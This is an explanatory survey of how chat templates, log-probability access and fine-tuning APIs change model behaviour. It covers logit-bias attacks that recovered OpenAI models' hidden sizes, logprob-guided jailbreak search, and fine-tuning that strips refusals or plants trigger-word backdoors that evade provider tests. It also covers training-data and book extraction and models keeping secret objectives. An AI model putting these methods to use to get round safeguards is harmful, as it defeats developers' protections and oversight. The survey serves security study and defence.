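For stories and common-sense questions, they generated ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured the average distance between answers to the same prompt:

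D = average of (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)) over all pairs of answers

Here eᵢ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of answer i. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. Three answers with pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would score 0.3. When the task was to complete a short everyday story, removing the template raised the score from 0.19 to 0.38 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 0.18 to 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.21 to 0.47 for Mistral 7B. Across five models and nine tasks, answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. The gap also appeared in Qwen3 models of every size tested.

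Replacing the template's markers with meaningless made-up ones restored only a little variety, as did replacing them with plain words for the two speakers. The layout of a conversation evidently matters more for variety than the particular tokens, much as it did for refusals in Llama 3. Raising the sampling temperature helped less when the template was present. On the short stories, telling one small Llama model to be creative raised its score from 0.20 to 0.23, while dropping the template raised it to 0.38.

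The distance measure doesn't distinguish an original answer from an off-task one, so some of the added variety may be worthless. Yun and colleagues measured this downside by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model with a chat template, then testing it with and without that template and scoring the results as percentages.

| Test | Base model | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
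|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 23.9 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 18.0 | 30.9 | 16.5 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Resolving pronouns (WSC273) | 81.7 | 74.0 | 79.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.1 | 48.7 | 48.8 |

On every test except general knowledge, the tuned model without its template scored much closer to the base model than to itself with the template. It lost the gains from tuning in mathematics and instruction-following, and recovered most or all of the losses elsewhere. This is some of the clearest evidence that removing the template restores base-like behaviour, but it comes from one small, lightly tuned model. Commercial chat models undergo far more tuning, and Maczan's counts of disclaimers suggest that they keep more of their assistant behaviour without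 the template.

Answers to open-ended questions also got worse without the template. When a second model picked the best of up to 32 answers to each of 805 questions, the version with the template won more often, no matter how many answers there were to choose from.

Yun and colleagues also tuned the same base model on bare instructions, with no markers at any stage. It scored 43.6% in mathematics and 31.4% on exact instructions, slightly better on both than the version tuned and tested with the template. Its answers to common-sense questions were about as varied as those the template-tuned model gave without its template, but on the two short-story tasks it recovered less than half of the lost variety. A developer could avoid part of the trade-off by training without markers, but would lose the separation between speakers that role tokens provide.

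## What do log-probabilities reveal that the text does not?

Reading log-probabilities, unlike editing the template, doesn't change what the model writes. The reply shows only which tokens the sampling rule picked. A single call that returns log-probabilities can also show how likely other tokens were, which might take thousands of calls to estimate from replies alone.

### From scores to probabilities

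At each position the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens could follow "Grey", with scores of 3 for "skies", 2 for "streets" and 1 for "seas". Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each log-probability is the token's score minus the same number, 3.41, so the gaps between log-probabilities are the same as the gaps between scores. This affects what a caller can work out about the model.

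An API that offers log-probabilities usually returns them only for the k most likely tokens, because sending a value for every token in the vocabulary would be slow and expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities, with k between 5 and 20.

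### Sampled tokens and supplied text

Log-probabilities for a generated reply include the alternative tokens at each step, but not the text that would have followed them. To learn how likely a chat model was to write some other sentence, even one it would almost never produce, a caller has to submit that sentence for scoring, which some completion endpoints allow.

OpenAI's completion endpoint once returned the log-probability of every token in a prompt in one call, if the caller requested log-probabilities and turned on `echo`, a setting that returned the prompt along with the output. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 OpenAI stopped callers from combining the two settings, though each still worked alone.

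Developers had ordinary reasons to want the combination. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is `logprobs` being deprecated, or will it eventually be available*, one described generating several completions under one prompt and ranking them by their likelihood under another. In *Logprobs are missing from the Chat endpoints*, another said that scoring prompts was a core use and that losing it would speed up a move to open-source models. OpenAI later added log-probabilities for generated tokens to its chat interface.

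If an interface doesn't score text supplied by the caller but allows both prefill and log-probabilities, the caller can partly reconstruct the scores. The caller prefills the first t tokens of a sentence, requests one more token, and looks up token t + 1 in the returned list of the k most likely tokens. A 40-token sentence takes 40 calls. If token t + 1 isn't in the list, the caller learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed.

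### What a refusal can hide

Suppose a chat model receives a harmful request, and its reply can open in these ways:

| First token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| "Sorry" | 0.035 | −3.35 |
| "Here" | 0.004 | −5.52 |
| Anything else | 0.001 | |

Suppose also that the model complies 90% of the time after "Here" and refuses after every other opening. The chance of compliance is then 0.004 × 0.9 = 0.0036. A tester who samples 100 replies has about a 70% chance of seeing only refusals, and would need more than 4,000 replies to estimate the rate to within about a quarter of its value. A single call that returns the top three log-probabilities shows "Here" at −5.52.

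The text can be even less informative if the service samples at a low temperature, a setting that divides every score before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, only about one reply in 58,000 would start with "Here". Log-probabilities are normally calculated at a temperature of 1, so they would still show the original probability of 0.004.

The first token's log-probability alone doesn't give the chance that the model complies. The tester also needs the chance that the model goes on to comply after a compliant opening, which can be estimated by prefilling that opening or by drawing many samples. If a compliant opening is too rare to appear in the top k tokens, the returned log-probabilities won't show it.

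Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such small probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a test set. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Small probabilities add up across many users, as they do over repeated calls. But much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include queries with higher ones than any in the test.

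The forecast extrapolates from the worst queries in the test:

1. Compute each query's elicitation probability p and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to the deployment, such as the top 1 in 100,000.

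In effect, the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third twice more, the probability is about 0.002 for the worst query in 10,000 and 0.017 for the worst in 100,000. The model would comply with that last query about once in 60 attempts, although no query in the test came near that rate.

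Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most of the experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability that the model would produce one specified harmful sentence. Log-probabilities for supplied text make it possible to calculate this in a single pass. Another version measured only the probability of the key word given the words before it, which assumes that an attacker could prefill those words.

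The main method's forecasts, based on 100 to 1,000 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true maximum over 10,000 to 90,000 queries 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

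The probability of one sentence is a poor measure of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and correctly predicted 75% of the time when the highest probability would exceed 0.5. The method assumes that users at deployment ask the same kinds of question as those in the test, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. The largest jump tested was a factor of 1,000, far smaller than the jump needed for a service that answers billions of queries.

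### Classification and confidence

Log-probabilities also turn a chat model into a classifier with a sliding threshold. Suppose a company wants to sort messages into complaints and everything else, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.50, with the rest spread over other openings. Counting only the two permitted labels, the chance of a complaint is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375

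The text would usually be "no", but a company that would rather read a few extra messages than miss a complaint could still send a person every message for which the probability of "yes" is above 0.2.

That threshold works as intended only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 37.5% of messages that score about 0.375 should be complaints. A token's probability describes how likely the model is to write it, which isn't necessarily how likely the statement is to be true. Chat tuning can make the two differ. For example, the preference for 7 that West and Potts found in tuned models doesn't predict which number a random draw would give. A caller needs to check the scores against labelled examples before relying on them.

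Developers use log-probabilities to score confidence. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini reported having to drop them and asked for another way to do this. A caller can ask the model how sure it is, but the reply is also generated text. Another option is to sample several answers and count how many agree, which multiplies the cost.

### Detecting silent changes to a model

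A test of refusals or accuracy applies only to the model behind the endpoint that day. Providers can later fine-tune the model, compress it to save money or change its hidden instructions without telling anyone. Chauvin and colleagues check for such changes by sending the letter "x" and reading the log-probabilities of the first output token.

The log-probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, because a provider processes many users' requests together and on different machines. The method therefore collects several responses from each period, averages the log-probability of each token, and computes

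S = average over tokens of |ā₁ − ā₂|

where ā₁ and ā₂ are a token's averages in the two periods. If three tokens move from −0.4, −1.5 and −3.0 to −0.5, −1.3 and −3.3, then S = 0.2. To judge whether 0.2 is unusual, the method shuffles the responses between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled data gives a value at least as large.

For a benchmark, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five open models, with changes ranging from one step of fine-tuning to heavy damage. The table compares their method with two others. The AUC is the chance that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5.

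| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first two methods overlap, so price is a stronger argument for log-probabilities than overall AUC. Log-probabilities were also better for detecting small changes. They reliably revealed a change when about 0.1% of a model's weights had been set to zero, while detection required about 6% with the algebra questions and half with the comparison of replies. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a common, light form of fine-tuning. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

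Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the original. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. A suspected change may come from new hardware or software rather than new weights. Such a change still matters to anyone trying to reproduce a result, but it's weaker evidence that users would notice a difference in the model's behaviour.

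### How scores expose the size of a model

The same numbers tell outsiders something about the model's construction. Just before the softmax, a language model has compressed everything it has read into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a matrix W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the scores:

z = W · g

where g is the hidden vector. The vocabulary is much larger than h. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096. The scores look like 32,000 separate numbers, but 4,096 numbers determine them all.

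The table shows this for a vocabulary of five and a hidden size of two. The three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3).

| Token | Row of W | Score after prompt A | Score after prompt B | Score after prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| sun | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| wind | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| fog | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| snow | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |

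An outsider sees only the last three columns. In every row, the score after C is twice the score after A minus the score after B. Any further prompt would also give a weighted sum of columns A and B. The rank of the table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Here it is two, the hidden size. The rank can never exceed the hidden size, and with enough varied prompts it will almost always equal it.

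The outsider can also work out some scores without requesting them. If a fourth prompt gives "rain" 5 and "sun" 0, the only mixture that fits is twice B minus A, so "wind", "fog" and "snow" must score 5, 10 and 5.

The outsider can recover W only up to a reversible mixing of its two columns, because applying the opposite mixing to the hidden vectors leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, doubling every number in W and halving every hidden vector gives the same scores.

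Real APIs returned only the top few log-probabilities, so an attacker first had to get the other scores. Logit bias made this possible. The attacker adds a large bias B to four chosen tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside the token R that was already the most likely. Since log-probabilities preserve gaps between scores,

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

where y is a reported log-probability. If B is 20 and the API reports −0.1 for token i and −15.1 for R, token i's real score is 5 below R's. Moving through the vocabulary four tokens at a time reveals every score relative to R.

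### What the attacks recovered

Carlini and colleagues first tried the rank method on six open models whose sizes they knew. It was right to within one for five of them. For the smallest GPT-2 it gave 757 instead of 768, apparently because that model really uses only 757 dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked five of its commercial models in early 2024:

| Model | Hidden size found | Cost of finding it | Final matrix | Cost of the matrix |
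|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Recovered | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Recovered | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. Carlini and colleagues withheld the two GPT-3.5 sizes at OpenAI's request and deleted the data they had collected.

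Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and got a rank between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty responses would inflate the rank, and suggested from this that the model might use about 7 billion parameters at a time. Both steps are uncertain, because OpenAI didn't always choose powers of two (babbage-002 has a width of 1,536) and models of the same width can differ a great deal in depth.

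Neither attack recovered anything from layers before the last. Those layers apply operations that aren't simple matrix multiplications, so the rank argument doesn't apply to them. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final matrix, but it worried them that anyone could extract exact parameters from a commercial model at all, and for a few dollars.

Finlayson and colleagues thought the leak was worth keeping because a customer could use it to check which model a provider is serving. The set of score columns a model can produce works as a signature, since even neighbouring training checkpoints of the same small model have different ones. If the scores change but the signature stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or only part of the model. This check gives more information than Chauvin and colleagues' method but costs far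 more.

### How OpenAI and Google responded

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023, according to a post that accompanied their paper and shares its title, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, though the post gives no further detail about Google's change.

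OpenAI's change is clearer because its customers noticed it. A bias still affects which token the model picks, but it no longer affects the log-probabilities that the API reports, so a caller can't use a bias to pull an unlikely token into the list of top tokens. A user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* says the list grew from 5 tokens to 20 at about the same time. That is still too few for the rank method, which needs scores for the same thousands of tokens after every prompt. The top 20 also differ from one prompt to the next.

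The change also broke a legitimate use. *Logit_bias does not work now* describes a user who had put a bias of 100 on a few tokens so that the list would cover only those. This is a natural way to build the complaint classifier above, since it guarantees that "yes" and "no" both appear.

Hiding the biased log-probabilities means the attack takes more queries, but doesn't prevent it. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score. An attacker can raise the bias on another token until the model picks it, and the bias needed equals the gap between the two tokens' scores. The best version of this search found by Carlini and colleagues took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 with log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues add that one person could pay for the model's signature and publish it. Others could then work out a full set of scores from only as many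 values as the hidden size, as in the five-token example.

The known attacks all need some form of logit bias, so removing it would stop them. Anthropic never offered it and so was never vulnerable to them. But removing it would also affect callers who use it to block unwanted words or keep output within a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead accept a list of forbidden tokens, which would keep some of those uses. A provider could also add random noise to the scores, but this would make them less accurate for everyone who relies on them.

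The 2024 changes protect the model's parameters, but the top 20 values can still reveal information about its input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained small classifiers to predict details of the input that the query hadn't asked about. Using only the top 20 values and as few as 100 training examples, the classifiers did better than chance on many of these details. Information that a model leaves out of its answer can therefore still be recovered from the probabilities. Accuracy was lower than with access to more of the scores, and a classifier that does better than chance may be far from reliable for any one input.

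### Searching for jailbreaks and copying a model

An automated search for jailbreaks tries many prompts and keeps the most promising. Nearly every early attempt ends in a refusal, so the text alone gives little basis for choosing between them. Log-probabilities show which prompts came closer to working. Suppose two prompts both fail, but the log-probability of a harmful answer is −14 after one and −9 after the other. The answer is about 150 times more likely after the second prompt, so the search continues from that one. The training loss that a fine-tuning service reports can serve as a similar signal.

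Jones and colleagues tested a modest version of this idea. A tester with a fixed budget could generate attack prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or far fewer with the more capable and more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forecasts from a small trial of each picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, against 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The benefit was small, and it came from choosing how to use the budget, not from improving any one prompt. The testers could also score any sentence they liked, an ability OpenAI's customers lost with the `echo` change.

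Log-probabilities can help a rival copy a model through distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce another's outputs. If the text so far is "Grey", a sampled word gives the new model only one possible next word, while log-probabilities give it the probability of each of several, such as "skies", "streets" and "seas", so it may need fewer queries to learn the same thing. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies the theory of this kind of copying for a simplified class of language models.

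Finlayson and colleagues expected their faster way of collecting full scores to do little harm, because copying models was already a known threat. *Magpie* supports them in one respect, since its generated text alone was enough to train a base model to follow instructions well. Hiding log-probabilities makes copying less efficient, but anyone who can buy enough replies can still do it.

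## How much base-like behaviour can a fine-tuning API bring back?

Log-probabilities show a caller how unlikely a reply is, while a fine-tuning API lets the caller train the model on examples of such replies until it is likely to produce them.

### What the caller sends and what comes back

Each example is a short conversation with a system prompt s, a user message u and the reply a that the caller wants. The service changes the weights θ by an amount Δθ that aims to minimise

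Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

so the wanted replies become more probable after those messages. In 2023, the only setting that OpenAI offered callers for GPT-3.5 Turbo was the number of epochs, or passes through the data. By 2025, as Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, describe, its service for GPT-4.1 also had settings for batch size and learning rate, and a weight of 0 or 1 on each assistant message that determined whether the model trained on it. Some services accept a reward instead of finished replies, in the form of a grader that scores the model's own attempts. In each case the caller gets a new endpoint for the tuned model.

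Fine-tuning differs from the other interfaces because its effect lasts across calls. In the toy calculation for prefill, the model had a 0.001 chance of producing a compliant opening and a 0.95 chance of complying after one. A prefill supplied that opening for one call. If fine-tuning raises the chance of a compliant opening to 0.9, the chance of compliance in each later call is about 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.86, without a prefill. Disabling prefill does not undo this change.

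Narrow training can also affect replies that have little to do with the examples. Li, Phuong and Tan trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then gave the original and tuned models an objective in the system prompt, told them to keep it secret, and questioned them after a long task. The original model never admitted to the objective, while the tuned model nearly always did and revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. Prefilling a full turn in which the original model appeared to have already confessed recovered none of the details. They couldn't compare fine-tuning with response prefill on the same model, because OpenAI's API offered only fine-tuning and Anthropic's offered only prefill.

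### Losing refusals after a few examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear evidence that a hosted fine-tuning service could undo safety training, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines, then tested both on 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5.

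| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. For Llama, it took five updates to the weights.

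The obedience examples contained nothing harmful. They taught the model to describe itself as fully obedient and to start harmless tasks with a fixed phrase of agreement. The researchers used the same system prompt in training and testing, and that prompt had no effect on the untuned models. This fits the shallow-alignment account, since a handful of examples could change the first few words of a reply.

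Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary public datasets that companies might use to make a model more helpful. Fine-tuning on either for one pass made both models less safe, though the deliberate attacks had a much larger effect. With Llama, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety more. A company that tunes a homework tutor could therefore accidentally weaken the model's refusals, and might not notice if it tested only homework questions.

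These results are for two 2023 models, not current ones. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about them before publication, so the company may have changed its safeguards since. Newer experiments show that hosted training can still change a model's behaviour well beyond the training examples. GPT-4.1's confessions are one case. In another, a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues found that training models to write insecure code made them misbehave on unrelated subjects. Neither result shows how many examples it would take to remove a current model's refusals.

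A model can lose its refusals without going back to behaving like a base model. After fine-tuning on 50 or 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to about 80% of the instructions, whereas the shallow-alignment study found a rate of 68.6% for the Llama-2-7B base model. The two studies prompted their models differently, so the gap may mean little. But the training examples were answers to requests, and a model trained on them may comply more often while still behaving like an assistant. Output that the model could only have learned in pre-training is better evidence that its earlier behaviour has returned.

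### Getting a chat model to emit its training data

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, first recovered memorised training data by prompting alone. They counted an output as memorised if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with known training data. They had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens in news articles written after their datasets were compiled, and doubled that figure to set the threshold.

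By this standard, roughly 0.1% to 1% of the output of nine open models was memorised text. With the usual methods, gpt-3.5-turbo seemed to have memorised almost nothing. The researchers then found a prompt, effective only on that model, that made it stop writing like a chat assistant and produce ordinary internet text. It emitted training data 150 times as often as under earlier attacks. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 examples, which they checked against nine terabytes of public web data. The accompanying web page, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, describes the model as falling back on its pre-training data. The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

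*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the paper, reports two attacks that undo alignment and together recovered thousands of training examples. One of them uses fine-tuning. Cooper (2026), a co-author of both versions, explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that Javier Rando tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public API to weaken its alignment. The tuned model then produced passages of *New York Times* articles that met the 50-token standard. The aim was to make the model complete text again. In effect, this gives the caller a raw completion endpoint inside a chat interface. The software still wraps each request in the template, but the model has learned to continue the text it finds there.

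*Retracing the Past* (2025) uses a stranger kind of training for the same purpose. It tunes aligned models, without a chat template, on questions paired with the wrong answers. This is meant to disrupt what the models have learned and make it easier to get them to output memorised text.

### Recovering books through a writing task

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, did not try to remove the assistant's manner. They taught models a task that a company selling writing software might want, which is to turn a plot summary into prose:

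1. They split an author's books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, and GPT-4o summarised each one at about half its length.
2. They trained a model to write the excerpt when given the summary, the author's name and a word count.
3. They gave the trained model summaries of a book that was not in the training data, sampled 100 replies to each, and searched them for passages from that book.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their providers' APIs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 through a service called Tinker. They tested the models on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed summaries of the books in its own words and never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. After fine-tuning, the longest passage it reproduced in a single reply was 467 words, from *The Hunger Games*. The choice of training author made little difference. Models trained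 only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text from books by more than 30 other writers, and five other pairings of training and test authors gave similar results.

The paper's main measure, book memorisation coverage, is the share of a book's words that fall within a passage of at least five words that also appears in at least one reply. It averaged 49% for models trained on Murakami and tested on other authors, and 35% when the training and test books were by the same author. The table shows the five cases in which matches of over 50 words made up the largest share of coverage.

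| Book | Model | Coverage by matches of 5 or more words | Share of the book in matches of over 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
| *Sapiens* | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 24.1% |

Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects the coverage figures. The five-word minimum for a match is far below the usual standard of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A book of 300 excerpts produces 30,000 replies, roughly 100 times as much text as the book, and a phrase that matches once counts everywhere it occurs in the book. The summaries also follow the original sentence order and may contain the author's phrases. Liu and colleagues remove runs of five or more words that appear in the prompt, but shorter phrases from the prompt can still help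 a model reach a match.

Their own breakdown supports much of this criticism. In the tests on other authors, matches of five to nine words account for 77% of the covered text, and matches of over 50 words account for 5.6%. Multiplying 5.6% by the average coverage shows that these longer matches make up roughly 3% of a typical book. *Coraline* is a real case of near-complete recall, but it's an exception.

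Cooper also objects that the paper lacks controls for chance matches. A version of the paper with two such controls addresses part of this objection. When Liu and colleagues compared a book with an unrelated one, coverage averaged 0.9%. When they compared it with a tuned model's replies about an unrelated book, coverage averaged 11.1%, nearly a third of the average in the same-author tests. The second figure excludes any help from the summaries, because the replies were based on summaries of a different book. Running the whole procedure on a novel published after the models finished training, like the one Ahmed and colleagues used, would be a better control.

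### Revealed or taught?

The fine-tuning data didn't include the test books, so the models can't have learned long passages of those books from it. They could have learned a style that produces many short matches, which is another reason to judge the result by long passages.

Among GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from an excerpt other than the one summarised, and one excerpt from *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. These matches suggest memorisation, because a summary is unlikely to reveal the wording of a scene it doesn't describe.

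Liu and colleagues also varied the training data and tested the resulting models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as training on Murakami. Training on machine-written stories in the same format raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long passages, so the task alone wasn't enough. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training text has to overlap with the model's pre-training data. That is plausible, but machine-written stories also differ from novels in style, and the comparison used a single book.

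Llama 3.1 405B gives the most direct measure of how much a chat model recovers, because Meta published both the base model and the chat model. The base model's coverage reached 92%, with passages of up to 2,680 words. In the chat model, coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. Training the chat model on other books, by Murakami, raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Coverage exaggerates the absolute amounts, but all three results use the same measure. Recall also returned for two French novels, although the new training was entirely in English.

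In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment on this question with much smaller models. They trained the models to associate people's names with email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of company emails, and then trained them on unrelated Wikipedia text until the models recalled fewer of the addresses. To recover the addresses without supplying any real ones, they had each model generate guesses, kept the guesses to which it assigned the highest probability, and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, on those.

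Recall of email addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models. When the same adapters were attached to two matched versions of a model, recall rose from 42% to 63% in the version that had seen the target addresses, but didn't rise in the version that had never seen them. Both versions should have improved if the adapters had simply taught the model how company email addresses are usually formed.

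The gain largely disappeared when the associations were random and had no pattern to exploit. The largest model had about 4 billion parameters, and unrelated training, rather than chat tuning, had suppressed the addresses. The method also needs access to token probabilities and adapters, which many hosted services don't provide. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can reveal stored associations, but it doesn't show how much a commercial chat model would reveal.

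Together, these results suggest that the training taught a way of responding and that the content came from pre-training. They don't show that all of the base model's behaviour returned. The tuned GPT-4o still followed an instruction and wrote to a requested length, which a base model might not do.

### Screening, safety examples and testing

A provider can screen the training data before fine-tuning starts. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through three public moderation tools, which flagged between 4% and 17% of the requests and between 17% and 27% of the answers. OpenAI's own fine-tuning screening let all 100 through. GPT-4 flagged every one, so better screening was already possible in 2023. But neither GPT-4 nor the other tools flagged the obedience examples, and Alpaca contains nothing that a filter should reject. Screening also requires the provider to read customers'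 data, which may be private.

More recently, in the book experiments, OpenAI's and Google's services both accepted thousands of passages from copyrighted novels as training data. Providers could filter out such passages, but fine-tuning on Woolf's novels also worked, and there would be no copyright reason to reject those.

The provider could also mix refusals of harmful requests into every customer's data, whether or not the customer wants them. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table reports their results using the same harmfulness rate as before.

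| Customer's data | Before tuning | Tuned without safety examples | Tuned with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 added) |
| 10 examples of obedience | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 added) |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 22.1% (1,000 added) |

Safety examples helped in every case but never restored the original rate. With Alpaca, adding 1,000 examples did no better than adding 250. The provider controls only the examples it adds, so an attacker could upload more data of their own.

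Providers can test a tuned model before release instead of guessing how the data will affect it, but this works only if the test triggers the harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each contained a few trigger words, and on 100 refusals that didn't. On the normal test, 4.2% of the replies were harmful, close to the original model's 1.8%. With the trigger words added, the rate was 63.3%. A provider that doesn't know the trigger would probably approve this model. A refusal test would also miss that a model had regained the ability to recall books, since a request for prose in an author's style looks harmless.

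Fine-tuning doesn't change filters that run outside the model. Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice that identified the book it had been about to recite, and this lowered some of its scores. But the filter still let through a reply containing 413 consecutive words of *Divergent*.

*Fun-tuning* (2025) showed with Gemini that attackers can use the reported training loss as a score signal, much like log-probabilities. Providers can also limit what callers learn from this loss.

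The most thorough defence against restored recall would be to remove the text from the model. In *Sleeping Secrets*, recovery weakened sharply after the researchers applied an unlearning method, which trains a model to lose chosen information. However, they also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning brought back information that unlearning had apparently removed. A provider that relies on unlearning would therefore need to test the model again after fine-tuning.

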